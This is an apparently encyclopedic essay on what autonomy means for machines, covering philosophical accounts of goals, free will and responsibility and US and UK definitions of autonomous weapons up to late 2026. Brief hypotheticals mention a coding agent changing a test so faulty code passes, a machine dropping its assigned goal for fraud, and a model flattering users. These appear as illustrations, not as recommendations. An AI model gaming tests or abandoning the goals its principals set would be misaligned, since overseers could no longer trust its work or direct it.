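A goal describes a state of the world to bring about. A motivation, such as greed, does not, but it may produce a goal, such as robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno describe a factory robot motivated by achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation. It normally sets itself the goal of fitting tyres, but switches to recharging when its battery runs low or resting when it is about to overheat. They call it autonomous because it generates these goals itself.

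Luck and d'Inverno, unlike Boden, treat autonomy as all or nothing. They also separate it from independence. In a later chapter with Steve Munroe, they point out that an autonomous agent can depend on others to achieve its goals. Someone who decides to build a house and hires a builder has still chosen the goal herself.

The factory robot does not have full autonomy, however, because it never chose to care about tyres. A robot vacuum that stops cleaning to recharge does much the same thing, and would seem to pass Luck and d'Inverno's test if its designers described its battery threshold as hunger. Luck and d'Inverno allow motivations to change in response to the environment, but such a change could happen without the robot deciding on it.

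### Hooker and Kim: autonomy as ethical reasoning

Hooker and Kim criticise Luck and d'Inverno for leaving rationality out of their account of autonomy. They argue that an agent pursuing its own agenda without constraints is dangerous, and that even a machine with an assigned goal can choose terrible means. For example, a caregiver robot could microwave its owner's cat to make dinner. They call such behaviour independence and reserve "autonomy" for agents that act on coherent reasons.

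According to one argument, an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it, and reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent. Another premise is that ethical principles are simply conditions for coherence. It follows that an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The main condition, which comes from Kant, is that an agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has them acting the same way. Hooker and Kim apply this to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren on routine journeys to save time. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens, and using one would no longer save time. A designer might try to avoid the problem by writing thousands of narrow rules, each allowing the siren on one route at one time of day, so that any single rule would make little difference to how drivers behave.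 But the real reason behind all the rules would still be to save time on routine journeys, so the designer has to test that reason.

The condition permits some lies. Employees in Amsterdam lied to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank's family was hiding. They wanted to avoid giving the family away, and they would still achieve that if everyone with the same reason lied, even if the police stopped believing them.

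The argument is least convincing where it moves from ethics to explaining actions. A con man lies to get money, and a detective who says so has explained what he did. The con man knows that lying would stop working if everyone did it, but also that most people will not. Hooker and Kim reply that he contradicts himself, because in treating his reason as a good one he adopts lying as a policy for everyone. Someone who does not already accept Kant's view of reasons can deny that he adopts any policy for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise observes that people seem able to govern themselves without being able to tell right from wrong.

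A machine can also have either autonomy in Hooker and Kim's sense or full autonomy without having the other. One machine might always keep its assigned goal of driving ambulances and test each of its plans by Kant's principle, without ever asking whether to do something else. Another might abandon its assigned goal after long reflection and take up fraud. Anyone who hopes that full autonomy would make machines safe needs an argument that the second machine is impossible, and calling it merely "independent" is not such an argument.

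Hooker and Kim say that a truly autonomous machine would have to produce reasons for its actions, because a neural network's output is only a cause of what the machine does. The machine would also need to run thought experiments, such as working out what drivers would do if every ambulance misused its siren. Hooker and Kim do not claim that anyone can build such a machine.

### Testing whether an AI model has goals of its own

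*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes AI systems that adjust their criteria of success as well as their actions. One method it mentions is reinforcement learning. If developers choose the rewards, the system may get new criteria without having decided on them, even though the change looks like revising a goal.

Suppose researchers ask an AI agent to maximise the profits of a simulated shop and leave it to run the shop for a year. If the agent pursues profit throughout, its behaviour fits both the finality argument and simple obedience, since it can still read the request. The researchers could delete the request halfway through to see whether the agent carries on, but if it did, it might be copying what it had done before. A steady goal would not count against full autonomy either, because full autonomy is a capacity to decide, and a person can reconsider her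 career every January and still choose to keep it each time.

If an agent asked by its owner to maximise profits starts giving food away to a charity, it may have changed its goal, lost track of the request, or concluded that generosity attracts customers. Researchers could tell some of these explanations apart by making the donations unprofitable and reminding the agent of the request. An agent that had only forgotten would go back to maximising profits.

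An AI agent's explanation of its actions would be weaker evidence of its goals than its behaviour. An agent that gives food to a charity can write a persuasive paragraph about hunger that has nothing to do with why it did so. A better test would be to change the facts its explanation relies on. If the agent says it is helping hungry families, and stops donating when it learns that the charity throws the food away, then hunger probably did influence it. If it also finds another way to feed people unprompted, and keeps doing so in new situations where nothing rewards it, researchers would have good evidence of a lasting goal that it was not given for the job.

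They would still not know whether the agent had decided on this goal or whether the shop had only brought out a concern for hungry people that the agent acquired in training. To find out, they would need to see whether the agent could question that concern too, and give it up for a reason.

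## Whether a machine built and trained by others can be fully autonomous

Suppose an AI agent questions a concern it acquired in training and gives it up for a good reason. A sceptic could object that developers also built its ability to question things, so the decision was really theirs. If that is right, no machine that people build could be fully autonomous, however well it reasons.

### The robot with the globe

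Selmer Bringsjord uses PERI, a robot in his laboratory, to argue that a machine programmed by people cannot be fully autonomous. PERI can hold a globe, which represents doing something morally good, or drop it, which represents doing something bad. As Sullins reports the argument, people wrote the program that determines which of these PERI does. PERI could surprise them only if they added a random factor, such as an electronic coin toss. But then chance would determine whether the globe falls, and PERI still would not have chosen.

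*On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) describes the same dilemma for artificial agents in general. Adding randomness only puts the agent under the control of a random program, and "random action is not the same as free action". The paper's conclusion is more optimistic than Bringsjord's, though. It argues that projective simulation, a way of processing information, could give machines a rudimentary kind of freedom.

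The argument looks stronger than it is because PERI is such a simple example. If PERI's program contains an instruction to drop the globe, then the programmers did choose that the globe would fall. But a program can determine what a machine does without the programmers having decided it. Nobody at the company that built a coding agent chose that it would rewrite a particular function, even if its program and the files it was working on determined that it would.

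Hooker and Kim hold that a machine can be a free agent even if its algorithms explain and predict everything it does. They imagine a household robot that neglects the dishes. When its owner asks why, it gives a reason to do with rust, and when asked how it knows about the rust, it cites its mechanic. If such conversations routinely make sense, the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent, though Hooker and Kim treat whether the owner must do so as a further question. PERI could not give any reason for dropping the globe, and this may be a better explanation of why it doesn't choose than the fact that it has a program.

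Joseph Emile Nadeau, whom Sullins also discusses, came to the opposite conclusion from Bringsjord. He held that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out its reasons, which only a strictly logical theorem prover could do. By this standard, robots that reasoned this way would be the first moral agents on Earth, and no human would be one. That makes the standard hard to accept, but Nadeau's view does show that following a program does not obviously rule out being free.

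### Do people have programs too?

Sullins replies to Bringsjord that upbringing and culture shape people too. He also compares programmers to parents, who influence a child's moral decisions but are not their only cause.

The comparison between a program and an upbringing is a good objection to the dilemma. When a woman finds a wallet and returns it, either the earlier state of her brain and surroundings determined that she would, or chance played some part. If this is enough to show that PERI never chooses, it also shows that she never does. Bringsjord therefore needs to identify a relevant difference between a program and an upbringing.

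Gransche suggests in *Normgiving Technology?* that people can accept a rule as binding or reject it, even though tradition, biology and fear of punishment all condition them. A person can even agree that everyone should follow a rule and still make a one-time exception for herself. Gransche thinks no robot could do that, and that being constructed makes a machine heteronomous, or subject to someone else's law. A truly autonomous car, he writes, might refuse to drive to Munich because it would rather rev its engine and enjoy the vibration. He points out that such a car would be useless. This gives manufacturers a good reason not to build one, but does not show that they couldn't.

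Suppose a woman's parents taught her never to borrow money. At thirty she can decide that the rule was bad advice and take out a mortgage. PERI cannot consider whether there is anything wrong with dropping globes. The parallel between PERI and people fails here because the woman can question and reject her rule, not because other people gave it to her. A machine that could examine its rules and reject some of them would be more like her than like PERI.

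### Johnson on designers' intentions

Deborah Johnson thinks a machine's behaviour stays tied to the people behind it even when no one is operating it. Her argument, as Tollon sets it out, concerns intentionality, the way that beliefs, desires and plans are directed at something. Johnson finds three kinds of intentionality in a computer system's behaviour: the designer's, the user's and the system's own, which comes entirely from the other two. When someone types a question into a search engine, for example, they supply the aim, and the reasons for each step the engine takes come from the people who wrote it. People's beliefs and desires, in contrast, do not get their direction from a designer.

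Johnson also holds that human decisions have a mysterious, non-deterministic aspect that makes people free and responsible. Tollon accuses her of presupposing this view, libertarianism, which many philosophers reject. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60 percent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Johnson also faces the other half of Bringsjord's dilemma. If human decisions are free because nothing determines them, she needs to explain how they differ from a robot's random factor.

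Tollon's objection is good, but it does not refute all of Johnson's view. Tollon mentions less demanding accounts of autonomy that do not depend on libertarianism, such as acting according to one's aims, or acting without coercion or manipulation. A coding agent may well act according to its aims. But if its designers manipulated it by giving it those aims, a compatibilist could also deny that it is autonomous.

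### Hakli and Mäkelä: how a machine gets its values

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä of the University of Helsinki argue that robots lack the autonomy that responsibility requires because of how they come to have their capacities. They make this argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) and in an earlier conference paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Critics of robot responsibility usually name some capacity that robots lack, such as the capacity to suffer, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers can build all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on one's own values, but argue that the robot would still lack the required autonomy.

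The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully for years about how to live, and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and completely approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

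Applied to robots, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent does not hold a value autonomously if the value is compelled, which means that the agent cannot shed it and did not arrange this itself.
3. A robot needs at least one built-in value, because otherwise it would have no motivation to do anything.
4. The robot cannot shed that value, and its engineers put it there.

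It follows that the value is compelled, which undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of that value.

Mele calls a value "practically unsheddable" if someone's psychological make-up prevents her from voluntarily creating the conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. His account allows for cases in which the person arranged this herself, such as a smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for tobacco.

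Hakli and Mäkelä support the third premise with reinforcement learning. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a formula that scores the results of its actions. Without one, it would have no basis for preferring one result to another, and so no motivation to learn. The robot may learn things that surprise its engineers, but the reward function they wrote guides everything it learns.

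Beth's case differs from a robot's because the brainwashers bypassed her existing ability to control her own mind, and a new robot has no such ability to bypass. Mele responds by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot shed. The agent identifies with these values and can give reasons for them, but Mele still considers them compelled. He would say the same of any agent whose values someone engineers before it has control over its mental life.

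Another of Mele's cases is even closer to engineering. Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that Ernie, the man who grows from it, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie has excellent self-control, deliberates rationally and does what she planned. According to Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Mele concludes that Ernie is neither free nor responsible. Other philosophers later suggested it is more accurate to say only that Ernie is not responsible for the thing Diana planned, but Mele had already described a version in which she plans everything he ever does.

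### Newborns do not choose their values either

A newborn baby gets hungry and dislikes pain. She did not choose these drives and will never be able to shed most of them. They also seem to do for her what a reward function does for a robot, since a baby who wanted nothing would have no motivation to learn. No engineer gave them to her, but as Hakli and Mäkelä point out, compulsion in Mele's sense does not need to come from an agent. A strict reading of the argument would therefore cast doubt on the responsibility of anyone who acts to avoid pain.

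Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the general form of this objection. They accept that outside factors may determine people's characters, but reply that the kind of determination matters. They describe a boy whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, but after a couple of years of killing he grows uncomfortable, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine this story about a robot.

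The soldier gives up nearly all his old values, but probably not all of them. If he left the army because he came to see how much suffering it caused, he judged his career by a concern about suffering that he already had, or was at least capable of feeling. A robot with one fixed value and many learned ones might similarly use the fixed value to reassess the others. How much the fixed value matters depends on how far it limits the agent's choices. A person who dislikes pain can still become a soldier, an activist or a dentist, but a machine rewarded for each paper clip has very little left to decide. An agent that cannot give up one of its values therefore doesn't necessarily lack autonomy.

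A more radical reply, which Frankfurt's account supports, is that history does not matter at all. Gudmunsen quotes Gary Watson, who finds it hard to see why being determined by another agent should take away someone's freedom if being determined by nature does not. This reply implies that Beth is free the morning after the brainwashing, which Michael McKenna calls jarring. But even if she is not free then, she may become free later. Suppose the brainwashers gave her new values but left her able to question them, and ten years later she has heard the best arguments for her old life and still prefers philosophy. The preference is then much more plausibly her own.

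This suggests that a machine could come to own its values by revising them, or by considering a change and deciding against it. But the review counts only if the machine can reach a conclusion that its engineers did not build in. The brainwashers in Mele's story also made sure that Beth's reflection would support her new values, so her approval shows only that the brainwashing worked. The same is true of a robot vacuum whose approval of cleaning is a built-in setting. The machine need not also choose every standard it uses in the review, since people cannot do that either.

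### Dispositions that no one wrote

Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text instead of writing out most of what it does, and they often discover its behaviors only by testing it. This is a problem for Johnson's claim that the intentions of designers and users wholly determine a system's intentionality. If a model flatters people, and neither its developers nor its users wanted it to, their intentions cannot explain what the flattery is for.

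It also weakens the third premise of Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. They treat the reward function as something the robot values, but many systems use the reward function only in training. Training may leave the system with dispositions that the rewards happened to encourage, just as evolution favoured people who had children without making everyone want children. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that these dispositions are compelled if the system cannot get rid of them, whatever their relation to the reward function.

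A disposition does not become an agent's own just because nobody planned it. Suppose the dean's brainwashers were incompetent, and Beth woke up with a passion for stamp collecting that nobody had intended. She would be no more autonomous than if the plan had worked. Likewise, a model's habit of flattery is not its own just because it surprised the developers.

Gudmunsen considers whether design always undermines autonomy. Gudmunsen defines design as intentionally changing something physical in a way that gives it a function that explains much of what it later does. A scientist who alters one gene to protect a future child from cancer has not designed the child in this sense, because the gene explains very little of her behaviour. Dogs are a borderline case, since breeders selected them for certain jobs over many generations. Artificial systems clearly count as designed, because the function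 their makers give them is the only one they have.

Gudmunsen concludes that design usually undermines autonomy, but that some designed agents could be autonomous. The most promising way to produce them would be artificial evolution, in which engineers set up an environment and let the agents in it develop over many generations. Like a newborn, an evolved machine would not have chosen its first values, but no one else would have chosen them either. It would therefore be harder to deny that the machine is autonomous while accepting that people are.

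### Is training more like upbringing or manipulation?

Upbringing changes as a child gets older. Parents teach a two-year-old not to bite long before she can assess their reasons. By the time she is twelve, they mostly have to persuade her, and she can argue back. Brainwashing is different because it never depends on what the victim thinks of the new values.

When its training starts, a language model has no values and cannot judge anything, so its developers have nothing to bypass. At this stage it is like a newborn, or the agent that Mele's devil creates. Later, developers typically reward some of its answers more than others, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in the network to make answers like the more rewarded ones more likely. By then the model may be able to discuss ethics and find flaws in a plan.

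Suppose a model often tells people that their business ideas will fail, and its developers want it to be more encouraging. They reward encouraging answers until it changes. The model might have been able to give excellent reasons for being blunt, but the training works just as well whether or not anyone could answer them. This is uncomfortably close to what the dean did to Beth. The developers could instead argue for encouragement in a conversation with the model. That would be more like persuading a twelve-year-old, but the effect would usually last only while the conversation was in the model's context.

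The comparison with Beth assumes that the model had its own values before the change. If its bluntness was only a habit of wording, the developers did not override any values, but the model was not autonomous to begin with. Ordinary upbringing also includes many rewards that no child agreed to. But a pupil who wins prizes for good manners can privately think the rules are silly and drop them once the prizes stop. Whether a model can withhold its agreement in this way during training is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models.

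Parents eventually lose most of their power over a child, but developers can usually retrain a model whenever they like. Training therefore resembles infancy at first but does not lead to independence. Developers could make training more like an upbringing by letting a model's considered objections affect what they train it to do.

### List's three conditions for free will

Christian List avoids most of these questions about history. He thinks it unrealistic to require that people control everything that shaped their personality, since no judge asks this of a defendant. A judge wants to know whether the defendant planned the crime or caused the harm while sleepwalking. In List's account, a person, animal or machine has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

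- *Intentional agency.* It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* There are different courses of action it could take.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to how it acts.

List would test whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as meeting them. This is similar to Dennett's intentional stance, but Dennett defines an intentional system as one that people can usefully predict in this way. List treats the explanation's success only as evidence that the system meets the conditions, just as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive.

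Dennett and List also disagree about whether choosing freely requires being able to do otherwise. Martin Luther reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett took this to show that people can choose freely even when they have no alternative. List replies that Luther could have renounced his views, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

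If free will requires alternative possibilities, it is less clear how a computer running a deterministic program could have it. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which the system is described. Suppose an agent's hardware could be in any one of six detailed states, all of which fit the description "believes the rounding function is faulty and wants the test to pass". From four of these states the agent rewrites the function, and from the other two it changes the test. Each detailed state leads to exactly one action, so the hardware is deterministic. But given only the agent's beliefs and goals, both actions are possible. List argues that the level of beliefs and goals is the one that matters for free will, because people explain choices at that level.

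A tossed coin can also land either way given an ordinary description of the toss, even if physics settles the result. List need not say that coins have free will, because they have no beliefs or goals. But an incompatibilist will object that, as with the coin, the other possibility appears only when the description leaves out the details. If the agent is in one of the four states that lead to rewriting the function, it could not have done anything else. List can reply that explanations in terms of choice are not just rough versions of explanations in terms of hardware, and that human choices are in the same position if brains are deterministic. This may not persuade an incompatibilist, but it means that determinism gives no reason to treat machines and people differently.

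For causal control, List uses two counterfactual tests, which concern what would happen if things were different. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if both of these are true:

- Without that mental state, the agent would not perform the action.
- With that mental state in other similar circumstances, the agent would still perform the action.

When List votes in a committee, his intention to vote yes passes both tests. Without that intention he would not raise his arm, and with it he would do so even if he were sitting in a different chair. The exact state of his brain does not pass, because he could have had the same intention and raised his arm even if a few neurons had fired differently. So the intention explains the action better than the exact brain state does, even though the brain produces both the intention and the action.

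### Applying the conditions to a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a payment program that is failing a test. The agent reads the error log, finds a function that rounds prices too early, and rewrites it.

Some critics deny that such an agent has beliefs, because language models can give inconsistent answers to different prompts and may only be reproducing statistical patterns. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who reply that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, so training might produce them. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of space and time that stayed stable across different prompts. An engineer could test the coding agent by moving the fault to another part of the program. If the agent finds it there too, it is useful to explain the agent's behaviour by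 what it believes about the fault and what it is trying to do.

The agent also seems to have alternatives. It could have changed the test so that the faulty program passed, or asked the developer for advice. Anyone who asks why it rewrote the function rather than changing the test is already treating both as options.

To test for causal control, the engineer could alter the error log so that it points to the tax calculation instead. If the agent no longer concludes that the rounding is at fault but still rewrites the rounding function, its belief about the rounding did not make the difference. The engineer could then restore the log, rename some files and reword the request. If the agent again concludes that the rounding is at fault but now changes the test, its belief does not reliably lead to the action. An agent has a good deal of control if it passes in nearly all such variations, and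 little if its choices depend on a comma in the request. List accepts that free will may come in degrees.

One objection is that the agent did nothing until the developer gave it a job. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that machines like this act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage their work, rather than on their own. List replies that an agent can have free will while it is making choices and be inactive the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He does not claim that any current system has free will, though he notes Martela's 2025 argument that agents built on language models already have functional free will.

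List denies that a thermostat or a chess computer has free will, because we can explain what they do at least as easily without mentioning choices. A chess computer follows a rule that assigns one next move to each position. That rule is a weak reason to deny it free will, since a coding agent on deterministic hardware also follows such a rule, though a far more complicated one. List allows that if people need to mention the chess computer's goal to state the rule, their explanation may still involve choice. The line between a chess computer and a coding agent is therefore less clear than he suggests.

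Even if the coding agent meets all three conditions, it is not fully autonomous. It chose how to fix the program, but the developer gave it that goal, and List's conditions do not require that it be able to reconsider the goal. Beth would meet the conditions too. She intends to work late, she could go home instead, and her intention explains why she stays. Free will in List's sense therefore requires more than engineering autonomy, which even a simple robot vacuum has, but less than full autonomy.

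The conditions come much closer to full autonomy if they apply to an agent's choice of final goals as well as its choice of actions. The agent would need to be able to evaluate its final goals and adopt others, and the goals it kept would have to depend on that evaluation. Hakli and Mäkelä's soldier seems to meet these conditions, because he would have stayed a mercenary if he had not come to think that what he was doing was wrong, and he would probably have left a different army for the same reason.

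A machine could in principle pass the same tests, even though others built it and gave it its first goals. It would have to give up a final goal when it found a good reason to, keep the goal when it found none, and do so in many situations. A coding agent that switches jobs because its user typed a new request does not pass, and neither does a model whose goals change only when its developers retrain it.

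## What the two meanings imply for blame and for law

A coding agent that works all night without an operator has engineering autonomy, and so does a weapon that finds its own targets. Neither can be assumed to choose its own final goals. But when a machine like this does harm, people may argue as follows:

1. The machine acted autonomously.
2. Autonomous agents answer for what they do.
3. So the machine answers for the harm.

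The first premise is true if "autonomously" means that nobody was steering. The second is plausible if the word means that the agent decides for itself what to pursue. The conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both premises, and neither meaning makes both true.

If the word refers to engineering autonomy throughout, the second premise is false, since it implies that a robot vacuum is responsible for tripping a visitor and a bacterium for causing an infection. If it refers to full autonomy, the first premise is false, because the vacuum never chose to clean floors. Philosophers call using a word in a different sense in each premise equivocation, and it is easy to miss here because each premise sounds reasonable by itself.

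Even full autonomy might not be enough for blame. A machine could choose its own final goals and still not know that its actions hurt people, and we don't usually blame agents who could not have known what they were doing.

### Sparrow on killer robots

The philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote in *Killer Robots* (2007) that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". Tollon objects that this view would make any autonomous military drone morally responsible for the harm it caused. He thinks Sparrow skips steps, such as asking whether the drone can adapt.

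In Tollon's example, a drone kills civilians at a location that a person wrongly chose before take-off. The drone flew and struck by itself, but it would be absurd to blame it for that person's choice.

Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He considered the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon itself, and found none of these answers satisfactory. It seems unfair to blame people for a choice the machine made, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish a machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

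The meaning of "autonomous" can shift in this argument too, at the step that excuses the officer. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to guard prisoners, and the soldier shoots them. We may blame the soldier and not the officer, because the soldier could have judged that shooting them was wrong and decided not to. A weapon that compares camera images with stored pictures of tanks makes no such judgment, so its independence from an operator does not excuse the officer as the soldier's decision might.

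If Sparrow's argument is about weapons that choose their own goals, it may be sound, but it does not apply to weapons that merely work without an operator. An officer who launches a weapon of the second kind can be held responsible for releasing a device that might hit the wrong thing, as someone can for laying a minefield. Tollon notes that Sparrow says he is agnostic about whether machines could be fully autonomous.

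### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. Tollon describes these gaps as cases where it is currently indeterminate who deserves moral praise or blame. He writes that as machines become more autonomous, it may become impossible to tell whether human error contributed to what happened.

His drone leaves no gap in responsibility, because a person chose the wrong location. But suppose the drone picks its own targets from camera images. Its engineers tested it on thousands of pictures, and the commander sent it to an area where she had good reason to expect only military vehicles. It attacks a farmer's lorry carrying drainpipes that look like rocket tubes. Nobody chose the lorry, broke a rule or ignored a warning.

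The usual reply is that the people who designed and deployed the machine remain responsible. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers "entirely agree" with a parliamentary committee that responsibility for using weapons cannot pass to machines. They list the stages at which people make decisions about a weapon. People test it and train its operators before use, choose its settings and monitor it during use, and investigate what happened and update the software afterwards. In the case of the lorry, people decided how many test pictures were enough and allowed the drone to fire without human approval.

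These decisions give people something to answer for, but a person can have to answer for harm without deserving blame for it. A dog's owner might have to explain a bite and pay for the stitches even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The reply shows that someone can owe the farmer's family an explanation and compensation, but not that anyone was at fault.

In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to the same committee, Enemark argues that blame must also be fair, and he counts this among the signs of meaningful human control. He says an organisation does not achieve such control by naming someone to take the blame if that person could neither understand what the AI was doing nor intervene. That person would be a scapegoat, and the real source of the harm would remain unknown.

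This makes the gap look narrower than Sparrow's argument suggests. If no one checked whether the drone could tell drainpipes from rocket tubes because it was no one's job, then whoever organised the work that way made a mistake. If people took every reasonable precaution and the drone still hit the lorry, the death is closer to an accident, and sometimes no one is to blame for an accident. It is harder to assign blame when a hundred people each made a small mistake that would not have mattered alone. This can also happen with a bridge or a medicine, but it may be more common with autonomous machines built from many companies' parts.

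Tollon also mentions "retribution gaps", in which people strongly want to punish someone for harm a machine caused, but no human is an appropriate target. People in experiments tend to blame a machine more when it seems independent, so they may be tempted to punish the machine instead. Enemark, however, calls AI "inherently unblameable and unpunishable".

If a fully autonomous machine thought about its goals and decided to commit fraud, its makers might be in a position like a criminal's parents, although Hakli and Mäkelä would object that the machine never chose the values it started with. The makers would still be responsible for releasing a machine that they knew could change its goals.

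### One weapon under two definitions

A law on autonomous weapons has to specify which weapons it covers, and the US and UK definitions that Enemark quotes are very different. Since 2012, the US government, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, has counted a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The UK government's definition required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control.

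The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. After launch, it searches a large area for an enemy's radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It does not need a link to an operator, but its designers limited how long and where it can fly.

The Harpy is autonomous under the US definition because its operators choose the area and the kind of target, but the weapon finds and attacks the particular radar on its own. It is not autonomous under the British definition, because it cannot understand why anyone wants the radar destroyed. Suppose its operators want to protect their aircraft, and the enemy's radar crew surrenders while the Harpy is overhead. A system that understood this intent could see that there was no longer a reason to attack, but the Harpy would attack anyway if the radar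 was still transmitting.

The definitions can be compared by applying them to a few other weapons.

| Weapon | US definition | Former UK definition |
|---|---|---|
| A drone whose remote pilot picks the target and fires | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Tollon's drone, which flies by itself to a location that a person chose | Not autonomous, because a person selected the target | Not autonomous |
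| The Harpy | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| An imagined weapon that, when told to keep an air base safe, works out what to attack | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Tollon's drone has engineering autonomy while it flies, but it falls outside the US definition, which concerns only selecting and attacking targets. Enemark similarly sees no serious ethical problem in letting AI handle a drone's take-off, landing and navigation if people perform the critical functions.

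The British definition requires much more than engineering autonomy but less than full autonomy. The machine must understand the commander's "higher-level intent" but need not form its own. The imagined weapon at the air base could be excellent at working out what its commander wants without ever considering whether the base is worth defending.

Enemark thought the British definition covered only weapons controlled by a highly sophisticated future AI. This made it easy for the Ministry of Defence to give the assurance he quotes, that it did not operate or plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Under that definition, a government could own a thousand Harpys and truthfully say the same. But the assurance would have become harder to keep as AI improved. A coding agent that works out what a developer wants from a vague request already does something similar to understanding higher-level intent.

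Equivocation can also make a weapon seem more controlled than it is. Enemark criticises people who defend a weapon by saying it is not "fully autonomous". That might be true only because a person performs one minor function, while people still have far too little control over whom the weapon kills.

### How Britain gave up its definition

In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, criticised the British definition for differing from those of most other governments. The committee thought this made it harder for Britain to take part in international debates, and wanted Britain to adopt a definition similar to those used elsewhere.

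Britain later withdrew its definition without replacing it. In December 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, complained in *Proceed with Caution* that Britain had no operational definition, and that this made it difficult to form a meaningful policy. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identifying or attacking targets. "Fully" here means complete operational independence. A Harpy would come close to meeting that definition, though it is designed to attack radars, not people.

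The UK Government rejected the proposal in February 2024 and said it did not intend to adopt any official definition at that time. One reason was that campaigners tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban, which the government thought would threaten British defence interests, given Russia's war in Ukraine. This explains why a government might prefer to have no definition, but it does not show that the Lords' definition was bad.

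The government's other, better reason is that the proposed definition concerns what a weapon *can* do, so a ban could cover a weapon that its users always prevent from acting autonomously. Sullins's definition avoids this problem because he asks whether a robot is under someone's direct control at the time. A law could likewise regulate how armies use a weapon as well as what it can do. But an army can remove a restriction much faster than it can redesign a weapon. Enemark warns that human control means less if someone can give it away by flicking a switch, which is a reason to regulate capabilities too.

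Britain still appears to have no official definition in late 2026. In its 2024 response, the government promised meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life, with the amount of human involvement depending on the circumstances. It suggested that a fast air-defence system might need more autonomy than would be appropriate in a city.

### The United States and the UN in late 2026

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement in Washington over what "autonomous weapons" means, despite the US definition, and recommends updating the definitions. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* (Formosa Deportiva) reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the directive may have changed since.

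The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new text says that future wars may be so fast that US forces have to adopt "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statements are compatible because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. Neither requires the philosophers' sense of autonomy, which would include deciding which side to fight for, because "completely autonomous" here means that a system runs without people.

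By December the Pentagon was also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners had issued deadlines for the command exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

In October 2026, 163 states at the United Nations voted for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states decide by consensus, so a large majority is not enough. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for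 a binding treaty and warned, among other things, that such weapons would erode accountability.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). States did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said this was still possible.

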